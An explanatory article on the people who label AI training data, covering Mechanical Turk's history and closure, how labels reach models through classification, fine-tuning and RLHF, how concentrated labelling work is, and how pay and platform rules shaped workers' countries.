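# Who labels AI training data: what worker concentration and pay predict about labellers and their bias

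## How do paid labellers' judgements get into an AI model?

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching human judgements to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. The judgement may be a category for a photograph, a rating, a written answer, or a choice between two answers from a chatbot. Labellers, the people who do this for pay, often have no direct tie to the company that builds the model. Some take tasks one at a time from an online platform, while others work through a data vendor, a firm that recruits and manages labellers for AI developers.

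Researchers who study paid online tasks have reported that a small share of the workers does most of the tasks, and that workers come disproportionately from places where the pay beats the local alternatives. A few facts about the labour market might therefore predict whose judgements a model has learned and which way those judgements lean. This would require that both patterns hold for the people who label, that their labels differ from other people's, and that the difference remains after training. Each of these conditions can fail separately.

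### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Most of the classic evidence comes from a single platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed for good on 30 September 2026.

Amazon Mechanical Turk began as a way to clean up Amazon's own shop. Around 2000, the site had tens of thousands of duplicate product pages, and the company's engineers gave up on writing software to find them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, a manager named Venky Harinarayan patented a system in which a computer would split such a job into small pieces, such as 100 product pages for can openers, and send each piece to a person over the internet. Amazon opened the system to outside customers in 2005. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton that had a human player hidden inside.

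The arrangement is the standard example of crowd work, in which a large pool of online workers choose from small paid tasks. A requester (the company or researcher paying for the work) posted a task and set its price, often a few cents. A worker accepted the task and submitted the work within the allotted time. The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject it, according to Amazon's *FAQs*, and could add a bonus. Workers were not paid for rejected work. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* required "good cause" for a rejection, but it defined the site as a mere venue and left disputes to the two parties. Workers were independent contractors, and the requester owned whatever they produced. Krystal Kauffman, who worked on the platform full time and later organised its workers, describes mass rejections of finished work and account suspensions by faulty algorithms. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical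 Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, also recalls having no meaningful choice about the low pay. A 2017 paper that IEEE Spectrum cites put the median wage at about $2 an hour.

Who did a task depended on qualifications and payment methods as well as the pay on offer. Requesters could reserve tasks for workers with a qualification. Amazon used statistical models to grant one of these, the Masters Qualification, based on approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work. Other qualifications were based on personal details that workers supplied. Outside the United States, workers were paid in Amazon gift cards unless they were eligible to use an American bank account.

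In 2018 Amazon tried to reposition Mechanical Turk as a labelling tool within SageMaker, its machine-learning product, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). It stopped admitting new customers on 30 July 2026 and announced the closure in late August, giving no reason beyond an "assessment". Requesters had until 30 October to approve the last submissions, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but that figure was not recent, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The same article cites a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46% of workers used AI models to complete their tasks. Even a complete record of who held the accounts in the platform's last years would therefore not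 show whether a judgement came from a worker or an AI model.

### Three routes from a label to a model

Labellers' judgements enter a model most simply as categories. A generation of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the objects in them. Its makers first considered using students, but estimated that the labelling would take about 19 years without a break, at two images a second and three checks per image. Mechanical Turk made the project feasible. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, credit 49,000 of its workers, from 167 countries, with the labelling between 2007 and 2010.

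The ImageNet researchers took their categories from WordNet, an English lexical database, and collected candidate photographs from search engines. Workers were shown a definition of a category and a set of candidates, and marked the photographs that contained it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that at least ten workers voted on an initial sample for each category, to establish how much agreement that category required. More workers then voted on each remaining image until its confidence score passed a threshold. An image might need five votes to be labelled a Burmese cat, but far fewer to be labelled a cat. When the researchers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors, a precision of 99.7%.

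That number depends on the question the workers answered. They confirmed or denied a label that the search had already proposed, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that the task offered no similar categories as alternatives. Someone who could not tell two breeds apart might well have said yes to either. The researchers chose the categories, the photographs and the form of the question, the workers answered yes or no, and an algorithm decided when there were enough votes. A classifier trained on about 1.2 million of these images could then sort photographs that no worker had seen.

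Labellers have much more discretion when they write answers. In supervised fine-tuning, they write the answers a model ought to give, and the developer trains an existing language model to imitate those answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. The contractors also wrote the prompts for about 11,300 of the roughly 12,700 training examples, although this count overstates how much they wrote because the researchers made several examples out of some instructions. The training data includes the labellers' choices about length, tone, wording and what to leave out, as well as the content of their answers.

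The researchers chose the writers by comparing candidates' judgements with their own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, and by grading the candidates' sample answers to sensitive prompts.

Choices between answers reach a model by a longer path, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36, each pair recording which answer the labeller judged better. Such records are preference data. From them the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The gap between two scores predicts the labeller's choice:

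P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Equal scores mean even odds that the labeller prefers A, a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores each answer. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. No person judges these answers, so the labellers' preferences affect the chatbot only through the reward model's estimate of them.

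Ouyang and colleagues measured how well that estimate applies to other people. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested each model on the remaining group. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others, while the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The small drop suggests a reward model mostly learns the preferences labellers share. The result is weaker evidence about people outside the team, since the whole team worked from the same instructions. The researchers also recruited labellers who had not taken the screening test. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the team did, but they came from the same vendors.

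The developer's labelling guidelines, the written instructions on how to judge each case, can also affect how a model behaves. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. Asked what a fast cannonball does to a pumpkin, it listed unpredictable factors and several possible outcomes. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. They suspected that labellers had therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference, but they did not test the explanation. If it is right, the hedging came from the developer's instructions, not from the contractors' temperament or nationality.

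In larger projects, developers reach labellers through a vendor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a smaller contract of around $500,000, with the data arriving in batches over six weeks. For the public dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Scale AI and the firm Translated managed more than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions, and three to five people judged each sample. The developers wrote the guidelines, which covered details such as whether computer code contained enough comments, and later excluded some samples from reward-model training. Outsiders can rarely trace the process in this much detail. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found the form of the labelling task mostly well described, but little on how the companies select and train labellers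 or filter the results. It also records a growing reliance on AI-generated feedback, in which a model applies the developer's written principles and does much of the labeller's work.

### What the two regularities predict

Concentration is the degree to which a few workers produce most of the labels. The prediction is that a small fraction of a large dataset's labellers will have produced most of its labels. A roughly even spread of labels across workers would refute this.

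A person's reservation wage is the lowest pay for which they will take a job, and it depends on their alternatives. The prediction about pay is that, for a given task and rate, a country should supply more labellers per person able to do the task the further the rate is above local reservation wages. When the rate rises, people with better alternatives should start to join. The prediction fails if the mix of countries depends on language, payment rules or a vendor's hiring plan, and not on the rate.

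Both regularities come from platforms where workers pick their own tasks and hours. Ouyang and colleagues instead chose the InstructGPT labellers by test, and kept the team to about 40 because close communication is easier with a small group working full time. The researchers therefore set the number of labellers and strongly influenced who they were, so it is unclear how far findings from Mechanical Turk apply to a managed workforce.

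Neither prediction is about bias. One country could supply half of a dataset's labels without skewing the dataset if its workers label the same way as everyone else.

### Errors, values and bias

Some disagreements between labellers come from label errors, which are labels that are wrong by a standard the labeller would accept, such as a missed object or a false statement marked true. Others are value differences, which are disagreements on questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether a joke is offensive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a similar line between noise and ambiguity in preference data, and gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. More votes and better instructions can correct errors, but a majority vote on a value difference only discards the minority's view.

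Some labels fit neither description, because the labeller had no settled view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed labellers who answered very inconsistently from two preference datasets. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. Pure noise would tend to cancel out, so the inconsistent answers must have leaned one way. But removing labellers also changes the mix of people in the pool, so some of the shift could reflect a difference in values.

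Averaging labellers' ratings reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of a bias they all share. Suppose labellers rate rudeness out of 100 and their personal standards scatter by about 10 points around some reference. The average of 25 independent labellers will then typically miss the reference by 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). If all 25 are 10 points stricter than the reference, averaging removes none of that difference. Averaging also requires many people whose ratings carry similar weight. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single labeller, and where one person labels a large part of a dataset, that person's quirk can affect the data much as a shared bias would.

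Labels are systematically biased when they are shifted in one direction relative to a stated reference population, and changing the reference can reverse the direction of the bias. Suppose 70% of labellers call a joke offensive. If the reference is the developer's guidelines and they class the joke as offensive, the other 30% are wrong and the labels are too lenient. If the reference is the chatbot's users and only 40% of them find it offensive, the same labels are too strict. If the reference is the world's adults and 70% of them find it offensive, the labels are unbiased.

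Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces such conflicts to what developers want labellers for. In the first model, labellers extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for, so the pool need not be representative as long as it judges as the developer would. In the second, labellers supply evidence. Evidence about a community's opinions requires a pool that mirrors the community, while evidence about what harms people requires a wide range of experience, whatever the proportions. In the third, labellers hold delegated authority, like a small legislature, which they can claim only if the selection was random and representative.

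The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so it made sense to test labellers against the developer's answers, with a 75% cutoff. Coyne compares this with a 2022 project in which Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. A test like OpenAI's would not suit a project meant to record what the public thinks, because it would remove people for holding the views the project set out to collect.

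## How much of the work is done by a few people?

A dataset with hundreds of labellers can still depend mostly on the judgement of a few dozen. Where labelling projects have published figures, a small minority usually did most of the work. For a model, the number of people in that minority matters more than the percentage. The busiest tenth of 69,000 workers is 6,900 people, but the busiest tenth of 56 contractors is only five or six.

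### One marketplace and three labelling jobs

The broadest records come from a commercial marketplace that gave academics its data on condition that they did not name it. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2017) covers 27 million small tasks that about 69,000 workers completed there between 2012 and 2016. The marketplace was an intermediary that drew workers from 139 sources, including Mechanical Turk, paid-survey sites and its own pool, and most workers chose their own tasks from those available. A tenth of the workers did more than 80% of the tasks, while the 52.7% who were active on only one day did 2.4%. On average, each one-day worker did about 18 tasks and each worker in the top tenth did more than 3,000.

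One-day visitors make any such distribution look extreme because they add many workers but almost no work. Without them, the same top tenth makes up about 21% of the remaining workers but still did about 82% of the remaining tasks. The true share of one-day visitors is probably lower than 52.7%, because the researchers had full records for only about 12,000 of the marketplace's 58,000 batches of tasks. Someone who came back for a batch outside the sample would look like a one-day visitor.

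Some of the unevenness came from differences between sources. Workers from a few sources averaged more than 10,000 tasks each, while workers from 40% of the sources averaged 20 or fewer. A requester using the same marketplace could therefore get a small group of regular workers or many people who each did only a few tasks, depending on which sources the job went to.

A marketplace total is a poor guide to any one dataset because it combines thousands of jobs, and a worker with 3,000 tasks might have spread them over fifty requesters. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) gives separate figures for three large Mechanical Turk jobs for Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. The busiest fifth of workers did 91.8% of the work in a job where 2,674 workers wrote short descriptions of parts of a photograph, 90.9% in one where 2,179 workers wrote and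 answered questions about photographs, and 88.9% in one where 3,913 workers checked whether such answers were right.

The work was also uneven within that fifth. The top 1% of the description writers, about 27 people, did nearly a quarter of the job. They averaged 5,455 tasks each, which is 45 eight-hour days at the researchers' estimate of four minutes a task. Two datasets that look independent can also share many of their main contributors. Of the 128 people who completed at least 100 question-writing tasks, 61 had also completed at least 100 description tasks.

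Hata and colleagues sent a survey to everyone who had done at least 100 tasks in any of the three jobs, and 305 of 815 people replied. About 73% of respondents were women and 27% were 50 or older, so they were older and more often female than Mechanical Turk workers in general. Workers who depend on the platform for income seem to have a different profile. In Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (2016), 49% of American workers who earned all or most of their income on Mechanical Turk were under 30, against 38% of those with other substantial income. They were also much less likely to have a college degree. Both findings may well be right, since living off the platform is not the same as sticking with one job, but no single demographic profile fits heavy contributors everywhere.

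Work is less concentrated where the rules limit how often one person can take part. Psychologists pooled records from 132 academic studies that they and their collaborators had run on Mechanical Turk, with 16,408 submissions from 7,498 workers. The most prolific 1% of workers made 11% of the submissions, and the most prolific 10% made 41%. By default, Mechanical Turk stopped a worker from completing the same task twice, so each worker could usually add only one submission per study. In a labelling job, every photograph is a new task, so one worker can label as many as are available.

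### How large was the pool?

Estimates of the Mechanical Turk workforce ran from about 7,300 people to Amazon's figure of more than 500,000. Part of this gap arises because a few people do much of the work.

The low estimate, from 2015, used a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. They catch *n*₁ fish, mark them and let them go. Later they catch *n*₂ fish and find that *m* of them carry a mark. If every fish is equally easy to catch, the lake holds about

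*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Researchers applied a version of this method to participants in studies run by seven laboratories and concluded that a typical laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers.

Surveys are more likely to reach some workers than others, however. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) used a survey that paid five cents and was posted every 15 minutes for 28 months. Each worker could answer at most once every 30 days, and 39,461 people gave 84,511 responses. The model accounted for differences in how likely workers were to take the survey and how long they stayed on the platform. The resulting estimate was a workforce of more than 100,000, with about 2,000 people active at any given moment.

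The simple formula can greatly underestimate the number of workers. Suppose there are 100,000 workers, of whom 2,000 are regulars with a 50% chance of appearing in any month's sample and 98,000 are occasional workers with a 1% chance. Each month's sample will contain about 1,000 regulars and 980 occasional workers. About 510 people will appear in both months, and all but ten of them will be regulars. The formula gives 1,980 × 1,980 / 510, or about 7,700 workers, because regulars are much more likely to appear in both samples.

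The people in the pool also changed. Difallah and colleagues estimated that half of the workers present at any time would leave within 12 to 18 months, while new arrivals kept the total fairly steady. According to CloudResearch's *How Many Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Are There in 2019?*, more than half of the American workers who took tasks through the company's recruitment tool in each of the preceding three years were new to the platform. A requester who collected data over a few weeks got whoever was working then, and might have got a rather different group two years later.

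### Why the work piles up

In the Pew survey, 24% of workers averaged 21 hours or more a week on Mechanical Turk, and 21% typically spent less than five. About 63% said they usually worked there every day, and a quarter earned all or most of their income there. A survey posted on the platform reaches frequent users more easily than occasional ones, so the typical account holder was probably less committed than the typical respondent.

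The psychologists who pooled their studies also surveyed 300 workers. The most productive did not report spending more time on the platform than the others, so hours alone do not explain why they did so much of the work. They were better at finding tasks. More than half of the workers surveyed kept a list of favourite requesters and watched for their new tasks, and the most productive were especially likely to do so. They were also quick to find the survey itself, although the psychologists had posted it from a new account that no one could have been following, and the most prolific tenth of workers in the pooled records made up about a quarter of the respondents.

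Workers have a reason to stay with a job they have practised. Hata and colleagues found that workers got faster with experience while their accuracy barely changed, and where pay is by the task, speed raises hourly earnings. A worker who takes four minutes on a 40-cent task earns $6 an hour, and one who learns to do it in three minutes earns $8. Workers who move to an unfamiliar job give up that advantage.

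Requesters also benefit from workers' practice. On the marketplace that Jain and colleagues studied, tasks from batches of more than 30 items took a median of 136 seconds, compared with 230 seconds for smaller batches. Workers also disagreed with one another about half as much in the larger batches. The researchers attributed this to experience and advised requesters to post their items together. This is only a correlation, though, and requesters with a lot of work to offer may also write clearer instructions. Either way, large batches of identical items suit workers who stay on one task for a long time.

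Strict quality standards further reduce the number of workers. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to stricter or looser standards for having their work accepted. Workers who already met the standard carried on as before. Those below a strict standard did not improve enough to meet it, and many left, so the stricter standard mainly changed who did the work.

A requester can also screen workers before the work starts. Good, Nanis and Su (2014), in *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to highlight the names of diseases in summaries of medical papers, for six cents a summary. Of the 346 people who took a qualification test, 145 passed and did at least one summary. Even among these 145, the work was uneven, with 23 people doing more than 100 summaries each and 65 doing ten or fewer. The researchers blocked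 only one worker for poor results, and the whole job took nine days, so almost everyone else who did little must have lost interest or arrived late.

Finally, requesters pick out good workers and keep them. In the Visual Genome jobs, a worker's average quality on the first five tasks predicted their quality on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4%. Hata and colleagues therefore recommended spotting good workers early and checking them less. Jain and colleagues report that workers with "skilled" status on the marketplace had access to more advanced and better-paid tasks. Some of them also wrote test questions and checked other people's work, so they influenced datasets beyond the labels they supplied.

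Requesters could limit this concentration, because the same marketplace let them cap how many tasks in a batch one worker could do. Asking several people to label each item also limits each person's share of the labels. With only one label per item and without a cap, one worker could label the whole dataset. Good and colleagues wanted 15 workers for every summary apart from the training examples, so no one could supply more than a fifteenth of those annotations.

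### Early language-model data

Much smaller workforces produced the first datasets used to train language models to follow human preferences. Developers had more control over who did this work, but a few people still did a large share of it.

WebGPT was a 2021 OpenAI model that searched the web and answered questions with references. Five of the 56 contractors who provided its data produced around half of it, and the others averaged about 1% each. Ten of the contractors were freelancers from Upwork, who provided about a quarter of the data. The other 46, who provided the rest, came from Surge AI, a data vendor that OpenAI brought in later to expand the team.

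Most of these contractors had a university degree, and all had passed a paid trial of a few hours in which OpenAI checked their work by hand. They earned an hourly wage, so working faster did not raise their pay. The team produced about 6,200 demonstrations of how to research and answer a question, which took roughly 15 minutes each, and about 21,500 comparisons between answers, which took roughly 10 minutes each. If the top five contractors' half of the data took half the hours, they each spent more than 500 hours on the project. That is about three months of full-time work, which few people can spare.

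For its 2022 project on helpful and harmless chatbots, Anthropic chose its long-term workers from among the busiest. It first invited Americans on Mechanical Turk who held the Masters Qualification, which Amazon granted partly for time on the platform. These workers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. Anthropic then assessed only the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data by then, judging them on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Writing was easier to spot-check than the workers' choices, and the team guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well.

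Workers who did well in this review went onto a list of "select" workers, joined a chat channel with the researchers, and stayed with the project throughout. Chalkidis describes this as screening the most prolific workers. Someone who wrote only a few conversations, even excellent ones, would not have been reviewed. Anthropic's selection reinforced the initial concentration, which the workers' own habits had produced.

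The figure of 80% from about 20 people describes the data at the time of selection. The mix of workers changed afterwards, partly because Anthropic also hired through Upwork, with similarly light vetting. Mechanical Turk workers as a whole supplied about 80% of the final datasets, but the match between the two figures is a coincidence. They produced data much faster than the Upwork freelancers, who were easier to pay by the hour.

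In another 2022 project, Anthropic paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into harmful or offensive answers, which is known as red teaming. The 324 participants, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, made 38,961 attempts. About 50 people made about 80% of these, or more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Only 115 participants answered a demographic survey, and it was anonymous, so Anthropic could not match the answers to the attempts or determine the demographics of the people who produced most of the data. Any breakdown of labellers by age or nationality has the same problem if it counts people rather than labels.

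A few people can also do much of the work when the workers are unpaid. Volunteers built OpenAssistant, an open collection of chatbot conversations. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. A small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the dataset, but the paper gives no percentage. Volunteers earned points for tasks, rose through levels and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points depended on how other volunteers rated a contribution, so scores did not depend on volume alone, but an all-time leaderboard still favours people who keep contributing.

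Kilcher and colleagues warn that the values and interests of the most engaged volunteers are probably over-represented. They surveyed volunteers through the project's chat server. Of the 270 who replied, 89% were men, and the median age was 26. The researchers expected active contributors to be the most likely to respond, so the results poorly represent all 13,500 volunteers but may better represent those who did most of the work.

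### The effective number of labellers

These figures are hard to compare as they stand, because "five people did half" and "fifty people did 80%" use different cut-offs. The effective number of labellers puts them on one scale. It is one divided by the sum of the squared work shares:

*N*(effective) = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²), where *s*₁ is the first person's share of the labels, *s*₂ the second person's, and so on

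If ten people each do a tenth of the work, the squares of their shares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is ten. If one person does 55% and the other nine do 5% each, the squares add up to 0.325 and the effective number is about three, which means the work is about as concentrated as if three people had shared it equally.

The squares come from how averaging works. Suppose again that labellers' personal standards scatter independently by about 10 points around some reference. The average over all the labels will typically miss the reference by 10 points divided by the square root of the effective number. For the lopsided team of ten, the typical miss is 5.7 points, compared with 3.2 if the ten shared the work equally.

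An exact calculation needs every person's share, and the language-model projects gave only the total for the top group. That is enough for an upper limit. For WebGPT, the most even split that fits the published figure gives each of the top five contractors 10% of the data and each of the other 51 just under 1%:

5 × 0.10² + 51 × 0.0098² ≈ 0.050 + 0.005 = 0.055, and 1 / 0.055 ≈ 18

Any inequality within either group increases the sum of squares and so lowers the effective number. For example, if one of the top five had done 20% of the work and the other four 7.5% each, the effective number would be about 15.

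For Anthropic's red-teaming data, the same method gives an effective number of at most about 77 out of 324 workers. For the helpful and harmless data at the time of selection, the 20 busiest workers contribute 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 to the sum, which limits the effective number to 31 however many people produced the remaining 20% of the data.

| Work | People | Share of the busiest | Effective number, at most | As a share of all people |
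|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, 2012–2016 (Jain and colleagues) | about 69,000 | 10% did over 80% | about 10,700 | 16% |
| Image descriptions (Hata and colleagues) | 2,674 | 20% did 91.8% | about 630 | 24% |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 56 | 5 people did about 50% | about 18 | 33% |
| Anthropic red teaming, 2022 | 324 | about 50 people did about 80% | about 77 | 24% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless data, at selection | not stated | about 20 people did about 80% | 31 | unknown |

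The language-model projects had far fewer workers than the older crowd work, but they do not look more concentrated relative to their headcounts. Individual quirks can cancel out much more with an effective number of 630 workers than with 18.

The true numbers may be well below these limits. The limit of 630 for the image descriptions is calculated as if everyone in the busiest fifth did the same amount of work. But the top 1% alone did nearly a quarter of the job, and counting them separately cuts the limit to about 320. A similar breakdown of WebGPT's top five could only lower its limit. The limits are also imprecise because the developers described most of these shares as approximate, so a limit of 18 could be 17 or 20.

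Some projects publish enough data to calculate the effective number of workers, not just its upper limit. The psychologists reported the average number of submissions per worker and how much it varied, which are the formula's only inputs. The effective number is roughly 2,400 to 2,500, about a third of their 7,498 participants, even though most studies accepted each person only once.

The effective number also helps to explain the dispute over the size of Mechanical Turk. When some workers are more likely to turn up than others, and those chances stay the same between samples, the simple capture formula tends towards the effective number of participants, not the headcount. In the invented example, 7,700 was the effective number for a pool of 100,000. The published estimate of 7,300 came from a more elaborate version of the method, so it will not match the effective number exactly, but it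 is better read as a measure of how many people a laboratory was drawing on in practice than as a count of everyone available.

The real figure could be lower still, because the formula treats each account as a separate judge. If several labellers paste in answers from the same AI model, they should count as one judge for those answers. Kilcher and colleagues could not rule out that some OpenAssistant volunteers had used automated tools, and the problem has become more serious as chatbots have improved.

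### What developers publish now

No leading developer appears to have published how much of the labelling each worker did for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Chalkidis's survey, which covers models up to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, found that developers typically reported 30 to 40 labellers for early projects, but it found no number for recent models. Anthropic states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with several platforms that engage and manage the workers, but it does not break the work down by person.

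The public HelpSteer3 dataset has about 6,400 labellers and at least three judgements per sample. Its effective number of labellers could still be anywhere from three to more than 6,400, because those figures don't show how the work was divided. A list of anonymous worker codes with the number of labels beside each would be enough to calculate the effective number.

A few people could have done most of the work on a large dataset only if each judgement was quick. Early projects collected between 50,000 and 200,000 comparisons, according to Chalkidis, and some later ones used millions. At WebGPT's pace of ten minutes each, a million comparisons would take about 167,000 hours. Five people could not have done half of that work, because each would have needed more than eight years of full-time work. At one minute per comparison, they could have done it in ten months.

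## Does pay decide which countries crowd workers come from?

A requester on a crowd-work platform usually offers everyone the same price in dollars, although wages in some countries are many times higher than in others. Five cents for labelling a photograph may be a good offer in Nairobi even though it is a poor one in Ohio. If people take the work whenever it is better than their alternatives, low prices should lead most workers on a platform to come from poor countries.

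### One price in four countries

*The Online Laboratory* (2010), a paper about economic experiments on Mechanical Turk, expresses a worker's decision as a simple rule. A task pays *p* and takes time *t*, and the worker accepts it if *p*/*t* is higher than their reservation wage, the lowest hourly pay they would take. The rule needs two corrections, because requesters can reject finished work and workers spend time on things nobody pays for:

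expected hourly earnings = *p* × *a* / (*t* + *u*), where *a* is the chance of approval, *u* is the unpaid time per task, and both times are in hours

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) has the best figures for unpaid time. They come from a browser plugin that showed workers their hourly earnings and logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. For every hour workers spent on tasks they submitted, they spent about 28 minutes on tasks they accepted and then gave up, and about three minutes between tasks. Requesters rejected only 0.6% of the submissions whose outcome the plugin recorded.

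Suppose a labelling task pays five cents and takes 41 seconds, the median time for a submitted task in the log. Ipeirotis reports in *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace* that 70% of the tasks requesters posted between January 2009 and April 2010 paid five cents or less. Counting only those 41 seconds, the worker earns $4.39 an hour. But each task also involves about 21 seconds of unpaid time, which lowers the hourly rate to about $2.90.

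In mid-2022 the US federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour. The legal minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi was about 15,200 shillings a month, or roughly 60 cents an hour. India's national floor was 178 rupees a day, or about 30 cents an hour, and Venezuela's minimum was 130 bolívares a month, or less than 20 cents an hour. An American who left a minimum-wage job for the five-cent task would lose 60% of their pay, while a Nairobi labourer on the minimum would earn almost five times as much and an Indian on the national floor almost ten times as much. Even at two cents a task, the work would pay $1.15 an hour, nearly twice the Nairobi minimum.

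Legal minimum wages only roughly indicate the lowest pay people would accept. Many people in India and Kenya work informally for less than the minimum, while those with a computer and good English can often earn more. Still, the gaps between countries are so large that Americans would have the least reason to join even after a generous adjustment for these differences.

### Low pay and a mostly American workforce

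Pay on Mechanical Turk was low enough to test the argument. Hara and colleagues estimated that the median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on how they counted overlapping tasks. Only 111 workers, about 4%, averaged more than $7.25 an hour.

The true median may be somewhat higher, because abandoned tasks account for most of the unpaid time and most of that time comes from a few long ones. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds, but the mean was more than six minutes. Some workers may have left a task open while they did something else, and the researchers trimmed the longest and shortest 5% of submitted tasks but not of abandoned ones. Pay would still be low after a correction, though. Even without the tasks that paid nothing, the median task paid $3.31 an hour, less than half the American minimum wage.

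Difallah and colleagues surveyed crowd workers from March 2015 to July 2017 and found that 75% of respondents lived in the United States, 16% in India, 1.1% in Canada and 0.7% in Britain. Indian workers were more willing than others to take the survey, so their true share was probably between 10% and 14%.

The United States supplied about 25 times as many workers per person as India. Language explains only part of this gap. The site was only in English, so many Indians could not have done the tasks, but about 130 million people reported speaking English in India's 2011 census. Even if we count only those people, India supplied just a third to a half as many workers per person as the United States.

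### Amazon's rules on payment and sign-up

Mechanical Turk's workforce was once less American. The Indian share rose and fell sharply within a few years, and Amazon's rules explain those swings better than wages do.

In the early years, when Amazon paid most foreign workers in gift cards, surveys typically found that 70% to 80% of workers were American. Amazon then began paying Indian workers in rupees. *Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, for which Ipeirotis surveyed 1,000 workers in February 2010, found that 46.8% were American and 34% were Indian. *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) put the Indian share at 5% in November 2008 and 36% a year later.

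The exact size of the jump is uncertain. The 2008 survey paid one cent and the 2009 survey paid ten, so they may have attracted different people. Ross and colleagues also ran three surveys during 2009 using nearly the same method, and these showed the same trend, though perhaps less dramatically. For February 2010, the month of Ipeirotis's survey, *ethics and tactics* puts the Indian share at 46%, 12 points higher than his survey did.

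The switch from gift cards to rupees acted like a pay rise for Indian workers. If a worker could sell a $10 gift card for only $5, a task that paid $2 an hour in gift cards was really worth $1 an hour. Local wages in India cannot have changed enough in one year to multiply the Indian share by seven, so the increase supports the idea that people take work that pays money they can spend. But Amazon chose which country got the rise, and a Kenyan or Filipino with the same reservation wage as an Indian worker still received gift cards.

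In 2013, *Beyond AMT* (Vakharia and Lease) noted that Amazon seemed to have stopped admitting new workers from abroad. Difallah and colleagues date the restriction to 2012. They also estimate that half of workers left the platform after 12 to 18 months, which helps test whether the restriction could account for the later fall in the Indian share. If no new Indian workers had joined for two and a half years, between 18% and 31% of the original group would have remained. If the total workforce held steady, an Indian share of 34% to 46% would have shrunk to between 6% and 14%. The corrected share of 10% to 14% lies in the upper part of that range. This check is rough, since the starting shares date from 2010 and Indian workers may have stayed longer than others, but it suggests that the restriction was enough to produce the fall.

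Difallah and colleagues saw the American share of workers drop sharply in May 2016 and inferred that Amazon had lifted the restriction. The shares of Canada and Britain, where wages are close to American ones, were among those that jumped. If low local wages had been the main attraction, the newcomers should have come mostly from poorer countries. The foreign shares then drifted back towards their earlier levels, possibly because many newcomers tried the work and found that it paid too little.

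### Which tasks could foreigners take?

A foreign worker with an account still could not take every task. In the week Pew Research Center examined, 19% of task groups were open only to people in the United States. Academic requesters restricted 39% of their task groups this way, and businesses restricted 16%. Tasks with a location requirement paid a median of $3.10 an hour in Hara and colleagues' log, compared with $2.54 for all tasks.

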